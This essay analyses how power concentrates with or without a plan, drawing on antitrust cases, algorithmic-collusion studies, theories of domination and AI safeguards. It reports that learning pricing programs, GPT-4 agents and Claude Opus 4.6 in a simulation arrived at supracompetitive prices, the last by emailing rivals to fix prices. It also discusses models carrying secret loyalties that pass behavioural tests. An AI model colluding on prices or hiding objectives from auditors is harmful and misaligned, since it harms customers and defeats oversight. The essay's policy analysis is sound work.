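A few companies can jointly control a market without any of them having a monopoly. Under American law, the legality of this depends on whether they agreed to do it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and people have gone to prison for fixing prices. But two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can each see that a price cut would win customers only until the other matched it. Both may keep their prices high for years without ever communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is legal.

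Courts look for evidence of an agreement beyond the parallel behaviour itself. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors demanding the same restrictions on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew the others had received the same demands. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because the plan made little sense for one distributor acting alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory.

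Courts apply a kind of replacement test to a whole industry. If any company in the same position would have acted the same way without help from the others, they don't infer an agreement. Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended that approach in 1962, arguing that a judge couldn't sensibly order a company to ignore how its competitors would react to its prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit collusion is voluntary, that each seller in effect accepts the others' offer to keep prices high, and that it harms customers as much as a cartel does. Turner's argument is stronger on remedies than on harm, but courts have mostly sided with him.

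A well-meant agreement between competitors may carry more legal risk than harmful conduct that each chose independently. The Second Circuit observed that some contracts restricting competition are unlawful "no matter how beneficent they may be". In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers and refused to consider the argument that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. AI laboratories break no law if each decides independently to withhold a dangerous model, but if they agree to do so, they may have to defend the agreement in court. Judges would probably be more lenient about shared safety tests than about a shared decision not to sell.

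### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Competition law distinguishes parallel behaviour from agreement on the assumption that people set prices, but many sellers now leave this to software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would collude without being told to, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

The simulation had two firms selling similar products, each made at a cost of 1 per unit. Both firms would charge about 1.47 if they competed and about 1.92 if they acted as one monopolist. Each firm's program could choose among 15 prices covering that range and a little beyond. It stored only the previous round's prices and couldn't communicate with the other program.

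The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with an estimate, Q, of how much profit every price would bring in the long run after every possible pair of previous prices. That makes 15 × 15 situations and 15 choices in each, or 3,375 estimates. After each round, the program updated one of them:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

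Here s is the pair of previous prices, p is the price just charged, and π is the profit it earned. The last term is the best estimate available in the new situation s′, multiplied by δ = 0.95 because later profit counts for slightly less. The learning rate α sets how far one result changes the old estimate. The programs chose prices almost at random at first, then gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate.

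Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π_N is the profit under competition and π_M the profit under monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. In one typical setting it was 85%. The competitive profit in this market is about 0.22 per firm and the monopoly profit about 0.34, so the programs earned about 0.32, or 44% more than competition would have given them. With three firms Δ was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

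High prices alone might mean only that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and then both raised their prices back to the old level over several more. This punishment was usually severe enough to make the original price cut unprofitable. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which economists expect from human cartels.

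This may not happen often in practice. In that typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its competitors' programs might behave differently from the simulated ones. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, found that similar programs trading stored electricity may reach high prices because they stop experimenting too soon, not because they have learned a sophisticated strategy.

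Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28% if both appeared to adopt the software and didn't change if only one did. The researchers had to infer from sudden changes in pricing which stations were using the software, but this pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

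Language models need much less practice to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in a market adapted from Calvano and colleagues'. The agents were instructed to make money over the long run, with no mention of collusion, but prices still rose well above the competitive level. Prices rose further when the instructions included a warning not to do anything that would harm profitability than when they included a reminder that lower prices sell more units. A manager could write either instruction without thinking about competitors.

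Unlike the agents in that experiment, those in a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs in early 2026 could talk to each other. Each agent managed a vending machine, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It emailed its three competitors and recruited them into a price-fixing arrangement, at $2.50 for a standard item.

If human managers had sent those emails, the case would be simple. A company is usually responsible for an employee who fixes prices, even against orders. In 1972, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels although its purchasing agent had been told not to join the boycott. Courts might extend that rule to software agents. A case involving two pricing programs that never communicate is harder, because there is no message to find and perhaps nobody foresaw the result. Such a case is emergent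 concentration on a small scale. The companies' managers may not even be negligent, though that becomes harder to argue as more of these experiments are published.

Enforcers have done better where competitors share a supplier of pricing software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords based on one another's confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using recent private data from competing landlords. California has also restricted shared pricing algorithms since January 2026. Neither measure covers programs that learn separately from public prices.

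### Market power and political power

Competition cases take so long that the market may change before they end. The government sued Alcoa in 1937 and won in 1945, but in 1950 a court declined to break the company up. By then the government had sold wartime aluminium plants to two competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, and those sales probably did more for competition than the lawsuit. The Google search case has lasted more than six years. At the growth rate in the earlier example of two laboratories, an AI company's computing power would grow about 244-fold in six years. The European thresholds were meant to avoid such delays, but the cloud investigations had run for more than a year without a decision.

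Courts also look for monopoly power, which the U.S. Supreme Court (1956) defined as the power to control prices or exclude competition. In that case, DuPont made almost three quarters of America's cellophane but less than a fifth of its flexible wrapping. The Court treated flexible wrapping as the market and found no monopoly. A company that supplied a fifth of the AI systems in every government department, bank and newspaper might likewise have no monopoly in any market, while knowing more about the country's affairs than anyone else.

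The founders of American antitrust law worried about more than prices. Hand quoted Senator Sherman on the helplessness of individuals before great aggregations of capital, and thought Congress might reasonably prefer many small producers to a system in which most people take direction from a few. As late as 1966, the year it decided Grinnell, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5% of the city's grocery sales, saying that Congress had wanted to prevent economic concentration by keeping many small competitors in business. But neither Hand's opinion nor the grocery ruling gave judges a way to measure political power, and since the late 1970s judges have focused on harm to consumers.

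One doctrine keeps competition law out of politics. In the 1950s, a group of railways ran a publicity campaign to turn lawmakers and the public against long-distance lorries, and persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have helped the truckers. The Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to attempts to influence legislation, even if their sole purpose is to destroy competitors. The justices wanted to protect the right to petition the government. The merger in the Apex story would still come under merger law, which requires no proof of intent. But *Noerr* would probably protect Apex's executives when they lobby for their council seats, whatever they plan to do with the seats.

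## How should a borderline case be classified?

Competition lawyers judge a monopolist mainly by its conduct, but their method assumes a market, and power over a ministry or an army may have no price or customers. An analyst can classify such a case by what the people involved wanted, what they did, how much power they ended up with, or what others would have done in their place. These tests often give different results.

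### Four tests

Under the intent test, a concentration of power was at least partly planned if anyone whose decisions contributed to it aimed at dominance, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and acted on that aim. Hadshar uses a version of this test as a working question in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, asking whether some actor is consciously trying to bring the concentration about. Evidence of intent comes from letters, memos and testimony, and from what people did when a first attempt failed.

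The replacement test is to imagine another competent person or firm in the actor's position just before the gain in power, with the same money, rivals and pressures. If most plausible replacements would have ended up with about the same power, the position explains the result better than the actor's character or plans do.

To apply the conduct test, an analyst lists the actor's steps and crosses out those that would have been worth taking even if they had no effect on any rival or overseer. The analyst then asks whether any remaining step shut out rivals or helped the actor escape a check, such as an election, a court or an audit. AI developers have similar rules for their models. According to *PowerBench* (2026), Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's prohibit helping to erode civic participation. A model usually cannot check a user's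 motives, but it can examine the request. *PowerBench* measures how much help models give to users who want to shift power, and whether the help depends on the user's nationality or language. Under a consistent conduct test, nationality and language should not affect how much help a model gives.

The outcome test measures how much power the actor holds and how hard it would be for others to take it back, regardless of how the actor gained that power. A supplier with 45% of a market may have much more power than one with 90% if its customers need five years to leave and the larger supplier's customers can leave within a month.

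Political power is harder to measure, but Hadshar, developing ideas from the researcher Nora Ammann, lists three kinds of checks on it that one can examine in turn. The first kind is formal, such as laws and elections. The second exists because money and military force are spread among many people, and the third because people can get information and the truth is often more convincing than lies. Hadshar thinks that losing one check makes the others much easier to erode, so a country that has lost one of the three may have lost more than a third of its protection.

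### Swapping the agents

The replacement test draws heavily on the work of AI researcher Andrew Critch. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and he catches up. The group still arrives, even though different people may lead at different times.

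Critch tells one story about AI several times, changing who does what. In the first version, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in the second they start with the engineers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In every version, any company that automates less than its competitors falls behind. This pressure leads to the same outcome each time, in which companies that nobody controls use up the resources people need to live.

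Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained in a comment under the name tkgilbert that a process is agent-agnostic if roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. To understand such a process in a market, one would look at whether the market has monopolies or unions and how regulation works before looking at any one firm.

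Critch wrote all the versions himself, so their similar endings show how such a process could work but not how common it is. They are also stories about human extinction, in which nobody keeps any power. When someone does end up with power, an analyst should ask both whether another holder of the position would have gained the same power and whether the position had to exist. Suppose a firm owns the only patent on an essential process. Any other owner would have dominated the market too, so the firm's managers pass the replacement test. But if nobody had held a patent, perhaps nobody would have dominated. In the urn model with strong feedback, some firm is bound to win, but chance decides which.

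A process that would continue if its agents were replaced may still involve many people with bad intentions. Critch describes two countries that each set up a system to retaliate with total destruction if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. He accepts that this could be called an accident, but says the practice of answering threats with threats was also an essential cause. In his view, explanations that focus on agents and explanations that focus on the process are as compatible as chemistry and biology.

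### The tests applied

| Case | Did anyone aim at dominance? | Would a replacement have gained the same power? | Did the actor exclude rivals or escape checks? | How much power, and how reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, 1912 to 1940 | The government couldn't prove it | Probably | Yes according to Judge Hand, doubtful by later standards | Over 90% of the market by Hand's count, until two competitors bought wartime plants |
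| Venice's old families, 1286 to 1323 | Disputed for 1297, almost certainly by 1323 | Unclear | Yes | Control of the government for centuries |
| East India Company in Bengal, 1757 to 1765 | Not the directors, but Clive was considering it by 1759 | Probably | Yes | Control of Bengal, though Parliament could restrain the Company |
| Apex's executives (fictional) | Yes by the end | Probably for the council seats and the merger, less likely for the biased advisers | Yes for the merger, unclear for the biased advice | Influence over every major decision, almost irreversible |
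| Nathan Reeves (fictional) | Yes, at least from his order for secret loyalty | Probably not | Yes | Control of the state, very hard to reverse |
| Laboratories that withhold their strongest models for safety | Not if safety is the real reason | Probably, if their models were as dangerous | No, if safety alone justifies the step | Possibly a large lead, reversible while rivals stay close |

The tests differ most on the Bengal case. It looks structural under the replacement test, because French officers in a similar position also intervened, but it looks like a power grab under the conduct test. Both results can be right, since an environment can regularly lead merchants to conspire. Replacing Clive would probably have changed little, but he still took part in a conspiracy.

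For Venice, the replacement cell is the doubtful one. Rich families in many other Italian cities lost to popular governments, which suggests that Venice's old families did something unusual. But the families in those other cities may have faced stronger opponents. In Puga and Trefler's model, any elite would have closed the council once it could defeat a revolt. Whether Venice's old families pass the replacement test depends on how much else about the city one keeps fixed when replacing them.

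Alcoa's classification under the conduct test depends on whether one follows Hand or the FTC's later DuPont decision. Under the outcome test, the company's market share makes the case serious on either view. The outcome was also reversible, and the government could sell its own factories to competitors without having to establish what Alcoa's managers had wanted.

In the Apex story, it is unclear whether the advisers' bias was planned. If careless training caused it, Apex's executives did nothing at that point to exclude anyone, yet they gained as much influence as if they had ordered the bias. A regulator who investigated only deliberate acts might clear the company while it took over the council.

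A laboratory that withholds a dangerous model in good faith passes the first three tests and may still gain a large lead. The outcome test is then useful as a warning, but it does not imply wrongdoing. 80,000 Hours suggests that when a developer can't safely share its best capabilities widely, it could share them with several trusted parties, such as auditors and Congress. The laboratory would keep its lead over competitors, but more people could check how it used that lead.

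### How each test fails

Intent is hard to observe, and people can hide it from themselves. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that someone takes power reluctantly, because others are racing to build unsafe AI and concentrating power seems the lesser evil. That person would still intend to take power, even if they were right about the danger. But someone who had planned to take power all along could give the same reason, and might even believe it.

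Secrecy is weak evidence of a plan. Powerful people who seek more power have a motive to hide what they are doing, but developers may also find it difficult to describe their systems without leaking sensitive information. Suppose that one in twenty executives is a plotter, that 90% of plotters keep their best models secret, and that 50% of other executives do so too. The chance that a secretive executive is a plotter is then

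(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5)

or about 9%. Learning about the secrecy raises the chance from 5%, but eleven out of twelve people it casts suspicion on would be innocent.

The result of the replacement test is hard to verify because nobody can rerun history with a different chief executive. Comparisons such as the one between the British and French companies help, but they are usually few, and no two positions are quite the same. Everyone involved could also be excused under the test. Suppose five laboratories are racing, and each has an independent 80% chance of building a system that gives its owner overwhelming power. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. If one laboratory withdraws, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.84%. Each laboratory can truthfully say that its withdrawal would barely reduce the danger, although the danger would disappear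 if all five withdrew.

Critch points out that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay away. So if an actor passes the replacement test, that may be a reason to seek an agreement among all the actors. It doesn't show that the actor had no choice or no duty to support such an agreement.

Someone applying the conduct test can easily overlook steps that do no harm separately. An expert quoted anonymously in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagines the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to the government, which uses it for surveillance. The companies may gather the data to improve their products and sell it for the money, and neither step has to exclude a rival. The government may buy it to catch criminals. Together, though, these steps could weaken everyone else's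 ability to oppose the companies and the government. Similarly, Reeves's replacement of his researchers could pass for an efficiency measure.

The problem is worse if concentrated wealth affects politics without any identifiable act. Katic and Mizruchi's *Enemy of the (democratic) state* uses data on 120 countries and argues that concentrated economic power, together with the business unity that tends to accompany it, may deter democracy. If this is right, an investigator could examine every contract and donation, find nothing improper, and still miss a loss of democratic control.

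The outcome test has the opposite fault, because it treats legitimate success as a problem. A company may have most of a market because it makes the best product, and an elected government with a large majority may face little effective opposition until the next election. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the top ten companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as evidence of centralisation. That share is easy to measure, but it reflects what investors expect those companies to earn, not whether anyone can challenge them.

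A high threshold would exclude most legitimate successes, but it would also exclude some obvious power grabs. 80,000 Hours is concerned about a small group making all the important decisions about the future, and notes that even a successful coup wouldn't automatically lead to this, because no government today has that much power. A dictator who used AI to seize one small country could therefore fall below the threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dispersed power isn't automatically safe, because dangerous capabilities may be harder to monitor and govern when many people have them.

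It is also hard to judge whether a concentration of power is reversible before somebody tries to reverse it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, argues that power used to be contestable largely because rulers needed soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could delay them. Nobody designed these obstacles, and they don't appear in any constitution, so people may not notice that AI has removed them until they need them. Most AI chips are so new that their ownership could still change quickly, so Grey and Segerie may be too pessimistic when they write that the concentration of AI infrastructure will be almost impossible to reverse once established.

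The tests are most useful when matched to the decision at hand. The outcome test can help a regulator decide which cases deserve attention. A court assigning blame needs evidence of conduct and usually of intent. The replacement test matters to a board considering whether a new chief executive would solve the problem.

### Three places for unplanned cases

One proposal is to widen "misuse" to include opportunists. This is most convincing when somebody who never planned to rule suddenly uses AI to take over a state. The chief executive in Forethought's drone story deliberately uses AI for a wrongful end, and deciding late is no excuse. But opportunists also include managers who build a factory or sign a customer whenever they can, as Alcoa's managers did. If their growth counts as misuse, the word no longer implies wrongdoing. A sensible limit is to add a judgement about legitimacy to the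 conduct test, and count opportunists as misusers from the moment they use AI to shut out rivals by wrongful means or to escape a legitimate check.

A second proposal, to put everything unplanned under structural risk, works well only for some cases. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests that AI might increase returns to scale by making it easier to coordinate people within a company, which would lead to more monopolistic markets without malice or incompetence. But an unplanned result can come from one person's carelessness. If a single engineer could have prevented the bias in Apex's advisers by checking the training, the risk wasn't structural by the usual definition, because changing one actor's behaviour would have made a large difference.

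Broad categories are also a problem because they include planned cases. For example, Grey and Segerie's list of systemic risks includes states using AI for surveillance and automated governance. Officials usually build surveillance systems on purpose, even if they do so because they fear other countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* avoids this problem by putting power centralisation under socioeconomic and environmental risks, a category defined by where the harm appears, not by its cause.

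The remaining proposal, from Hadshar, is to treat power-seeking and emergent concentration as two ends of a spectrum. She doubts that strictly separating them would help much. She also sees no obvious reason why emergent concentration would be less bad, and invites anyone with a strong preference to argue for it. Most people would lose their influence either way. She does want more detailed categories than her diagram provides, so she isn't against classification in general.

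Borderline cases would be better classified on two separate scales, one for how far somebody aimed at the concentration of power and another for how far it would have happened with someone else in that person's position. A single spectrum from planned to structural is an improvement on two categories, but it doesn't represent Bengal very well. The officers there had plans, and they were also under strong pressures that would have affected anyone in their place. A single spectrum would put Bengal in the middle, alongside a case with a vague plan and weak pressure, even though the two have little in common.

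### Who needs a line?

A graded scale is no use to a court deciding liability, because the court must eventually say yes or no, even if the evidence is finely balanced. Defendants also need some idea beforehand of where the line will be. Lawmakers can draw it at particular acts, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, which would be easier to prove than a wish to rule.

Forecasters also need a rule for what counts as a power grab, though any clear rule will do. Suppose two forecasters agree that by 2040 there is a 10% chance of a takeover like Reeves's and a separate 15% chance of a gradual one like Apex's. One may still put the probability of an AI-enabled power grab at 10% and the other at 25%, only because they disagree about whether a case like Apex's counts.

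Choosing a safeguard may require only a rough estimate. Suppose that audits for secret loyalties would prevent half of all planned concentrations, that sharing out computing power would prevent a third of unplanned ones, and that a government can afford only one of these measures. If a fraction p of the danger is planned, audits are better when

p/2 > (1 − p)/3

which is true when p is above 40%. Officials who think the figure is about 70% can choose audits without settling every borderline case, but at 45% the borderline cases could change the decision.

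The calculation assumes that every case is either planned or unplanned, but many need both a plan and an opportunity. Reeves could take over only because the government had already put all frontier development under one man, but centralisation alone wouldn't have made him head of state. Either an audit or a more divided project might have stopped him. Hadshar's doubts about strictly separating planned from unplanned cases are therefore most persuasive for choosing safeguards and least persuasive for assigning liability.

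### Classifying by stage

Asking separately how an actor gained power and how the actor keeps it removes much of the difficulty. Stead and Hobbs already treat acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment as separate components, and want to use them to find the best points for intervention. Each component can also be classified by whether anyone planned it.

A single episode can start as unplanned and become planned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. They might have gained the advantage through ordinary competition, but they would have to decide to make it permanent. Venice's merchants and their descendants went through the same two stages over a much longer period.

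The deliberate step can also come first. An official might gain power by hacking into a ministry's AI systems or giving them a secret loyalty, and then keep it without much further effort. The mechanisms of entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs list include technological dependency, which can develop because alternatives disappear, and human redundancy, which means that people lose leverage once nobody needs their labour or cooperation. Employers and armies could cause this redundancy to save money, without knowing about the official's plan. An investigator who assumed that plans always come late would look for the wrong evidence.

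The people responsible may change along with the type of concentration, as they did in Bengal. Company officers gained control of the province, but after 1784 ministers in London had the final say over how Britain kept it, so asking whether "the Company" planned both makes little sense. Each stage should be classified separately, with its own list of actors.

Sometimes the stages overlap. Each new Alcoa plant increased the company's output and discouraged competitors, so the company gained power and kept it with the same step. Apex's council seats gave its executives more influence and made it harder for the council to restrain them. 80,000 Hours expects wealth, control over institutions and control over information to reinforce one another, which would make such overlaps common. In those cases an analyst can still date particular decisions, such as a motion, a contract or an order to engineers,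 and apply the tests to each.

The same method helps classify the company imagined at the start, whose directors found that nobody could check them. Its rise was emergent concentration, and nothing the directors decide later changes how the company gained its power. If they decide to keep their position by building better systems, and they leave the regulator and the newspapers free to switch suppliers, they haven't seized power, though the outcome may still be dangerous. If they order engineers to make the regulator's system hide evidence against the company, the power grab begins with that order.

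## What changes in practice if nobody planned it?

A company's directors may come to hold power that nobody can check, even if they never sought it. The people who depend on the company are at the directors' mercy whether or not the directors sought that power. How they got it could still affect how badly they behave, and it certainly affects which safeguards would have helped.

### Is unplanned concentration less bad?

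The main reason to think a planned seizure of power would be worse than an unplanned concentration is that it may put worse people in charge. 80,000 Hours argues that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and that some may want to cause harm. Power that builds up through ordinary business goes to whoever runs the winning company, and that person may be no worse than anyone else.

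Suppose that one in ten of the people in a position to gain overwhelming power is malevolent, and that malevolent people are five times as likely as the others to seize it. The chance that a successful usurper is malevolent is then

(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1)

or about 36%, compared with 10% for someone who came by the power accidentally. The real gap may be smaller, because competition for the top job in a large company also favours some kinds of people, and probably not the most modest.

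Power may also corrupt whoever holds it. 80,000 Hours expects even well-meaning rulers to be strongly tempted to neglect other people's interests when those become inconvenient, because rulers whose position is secure lose nothing by doing so. If 30% of well-meaning rulers give in, the chance of a bad ruler rises to 55% after a seizure and 37% after an accident. The gap between the two narrows from 26 percentage points to 18, and would close only if power corrupted everyone.

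Even under kind rulers, most people would have no say in decisions that shape their lives. On some philosophical views, which 80,000 Hours takes seriously, that is unjust even if everyone is rich. A small ruling group might also never question its own values, and 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the Victorians' moral blind spots becoming permanent policy. These harms are the same whether or not the group planned to rule.

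Drift toward concentrated power is in one way harder to resist than a plot to seize it. A coup happens on a particular day, when soldiers can refuse orders and crowds can fill the streets. Venice's excluded families had a law to rebel against. People who lose their influence gradually, through many contracts and software updates, may never see a moment when resistance seems worth the risk.

When power concentrates without a plan, no adversary is working to defeat attempts to prevent it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, said she worried more about bad actors for that reason, since they deliberately try to steer events. Hadshar wondered whether some structural forces also behave like adversaries. Companies under competitive pressure do look for ways around a new rule, much as a plotter would. If she had to choose, though, Hadshar agreed with Qureshi, and she thought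 we would probably get a world of powerful people scheming for advantage.

A planned concentration of power is probably somewhat worse than an unplanned one of the same size. That is a weak reason to neglect the unplanned kind, which could easily be more likely.

### Does domination need a dominator?

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines dominating power as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. A slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them, because they depend on his continuing goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, for Pettit and his allies, self-restraint by the powerful doesn't reduce domination, and almost nothing short of an outside check does.

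On this account, a company dominates a ministry if the ministry can't function without the company's AI systems and nothing outside the company prevents its directors from withdrawing them. This is true even if the company never planned to dominate the ministry and never uses its power. A public-spirited charter doesn't change this if the directors can rewrite it.

Pettit thinks that domination requires a person or an organised group to do the dominating. The political theorist Frank Lovett, who shares this view, writes that "to be dominated is to have a master". This requirement matters when power lies with several companies that have made no agreement with each other. Lovett counts a group only if it has worked out how to act together, or is about to. Otherwise everyone would always be dominated, because any crowd could in principle gang up on any individual.

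Suppose one of three AI suppliers refuses to serve a newspaper that has angered it. If the other two would also refuse, because each expects the others to, the three may dominate the newspaper without ever having made a plan. They don't dominate it if either of the other two would take it as a customer.

Pettit thinks that a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park dominates his victim. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) argues that this depends on the society around them, to which Pettit pays too little attention. An ordinary mugger has an "opportunistic" capacity to interfere, meaning that it depends on lucky circumstances and vanishes when these change. The word describes his power, not whether he had a plan. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, his capacity to interfere with them is robust. He then dominates the women he has noticed in the park, but not the men,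 since he would face punishment for robbing them.

The mugger's power over women relies on police officers, judges and neighbours who look away. Gädeke calls them peripheral agents, because they sustain the practice without dominating anyone themselves. A woman who avoids men altogether still lives under norms that deny her an equal voice, a condition Gädeke calls systemic domination. *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (Hasan, 2021) goes further and argues that institutions themselves dominate. For Hasan, the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker.

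Even employers may be subject to this kind of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as saying that market forces dominate producers, who must choose whatever is most profitable or go out of business. An AI executive would be dominated in this way, despite her power over her customers, if she wanted to slow down but expected competitors to ruin her company as a result.

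Pettit's side replies that norms and markets make domination possible but don't dominate anyone. The two sides can agree about most cases of unplanned concentration, since somebody usually ends up holding the power, and Pettit thinks a person can dominate others without having wanted that power. They would disagree about a country where AI does all the work and officials no longer listen to the unemployed, but no single company or official could do much to any of them. Gädeke could call this domination, while Pettit would see only a risk of it.

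The dispute affects what people try to fix. Gädeke warns that counting every passing threat as domination can make domination look like an anomaly caused by individual wrongdoers rather than a feature of the whole society. Reformers who make that mistake may replace a chief executive but leave the next one with the same power.

### Who has to act when nobody is to blame?

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) developed an answer from the example of sweatshops. She describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney ordered clothes made in the Philippines from an importer, who passed the order to an exporter, who hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Workers in such chains often received less than 6% of the retail price. The factory owners could say, often truthfully, that competitors would undercut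 them if they paid more. The retailers often had no legal responsibility for the factories.

Most people approach such cases with what Young calls the liability model. They look for someone whose voluntary, informed action caused the harm, so they can punish that person or demand compensation. Young still applies this model to managers who break labour law and thugs who beat workers. But it doesn't cover the many people who contribute to an injustice by following normal rules and whose individual effects nobody can trace.

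Young's alternative, the social connection model, gives everyone who contributes to an unjust process a share of the responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility is mainly about the future because the process continues, and Young notes that for each factory that closes, two more are likely to open. People can meet this responsibility only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott won't change the industry.

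Under Young's model, customers who choose the best AI system, investors who back the market leader and ministries that sign the contracts would all share responsibility. The victims would share it too. Young argues that sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in reform and know things that outsiders don't, though they may need outside support to organise. Small firms that depend on one AI supplier are in a similar position.

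All this assumes that the result is unjust, but a result can be harmful without being unjust. In the essay collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives the example of shops that lose trade when millions of people start buying online. A start-up that loses its customers to a better AI system suffers much the same kind of harm, and has a weaker complaint than citizens who lose their influence over the government.

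The obvious objection to Young's model is that it is too lenient on powerful opportunists. She writes that executives "rightly become indignant" when they take activists to be blaming them for factory conditions. Someone who has spent ten years taking every chance to get ahead of his competitors could use the same reasoning to reject blame. Wolff reports that several critics find Young's contrast between liability and structural injustice too stark, because powerful people and companies can deliberately create structures that trap others. He agrees, and thinks this may even be true of sweatshops.

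Maeve McKeown's chapter in *What Is Structural Injustice?* divides structural injustice into pure, avoidable and deliberate kinds. It is pure if no single actor could have prevented it, avoidable if powerful actors could change it but don't, and deliberate if they keep it going because they gain from it. Customers' dependence on one supplier would be an avoidable injustice if an executive could have made it easy to switch but didn't bother, and a deliberate one if the executive lobbied against a law that would have let them switch.

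Ordinary people may also be blamed too little. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters, who helped continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

Young can reply that she never meant to replace liability, and that people with more power to influence a process have more responsibility for changing it. A chief executive therefore has far more of this responsibility than a customer. But being responsible for changing a process is different from being at fault, and some opportunists are at fault. Estlund (2020) points out that an injustice without ill will could still come from wrongful conduct. Directors who ignored a serious warning to save money were reckless, even if they meant no harm.

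In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) suggests a way to connect the two models. She argues that people who hold a position of power should acknowledge and undermine it, because simply using it tacitly reaffirms it. Directors who discover that nobody can check them might let in outside auditors and help their customers connect other suppliers' systems. If they refuse, others can fairly blame them for refusing, even if they gained their power innocently.

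### Safeguards that look for a culprit

Some safeguards work by finding or obstructing people who are secretly trying to gain power. For example, Forethought recommends auditing AI models for secret loyalties. A model might have learned to pass behavioural tests despite having a hidden objective, so auditors would need access to its internal workings and training data. Ideally they would also see the code that produced the data and the full history of changes to that code. Forethought recommends outside auditors because a company's own staff have a conflict of interest.

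Developers can also make it harder to insert a loyalty by putting different teams in charge of different stages of development and having several people review every piece of code. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered the model. These precautions have to work against the chief executive, who is both the most likely culprit and the person best placed to demand an exception.

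Models can refuse to help with a seizure of power only if they recognise it. Forethought notes that some steps, such as lobbying, look legal in a single conversation. Developers would therefore need to keep records and look for patterns over many sessions. Training models to obey the law isn't enough either, because giving an AI system a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

Legal protection for whistleblowers helps if an insider knows about the plan. A plotter who has replaced his staff with AI has few people left who could report him, so Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when anyone asks for help with a coup.

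Most of these measures would detect little in a case of drift. If careless training had biased the advisers in the Apex story, employees would have had no secret order to leak, and the models would have had no improper request to refuse. Auditors might still have noticed the bias. But in her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said such audits do little against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any hidden loyalty.

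### Safeguards that don't need one

Other measures limit how much power anyone can accumulate, whatever they intend. Forethought wants developers to share AI capabilities as widely as is safe for each one. Most people could have AI that helps with strategic planning. People who secure critical systems should get hacking capabilities before anyone else, so that they can fix weaknesses. Employees and auditors should have access to the systems that do AI research, since otherwise they might be unable to detect a sophisticated secret loyalty. Military capabilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them.

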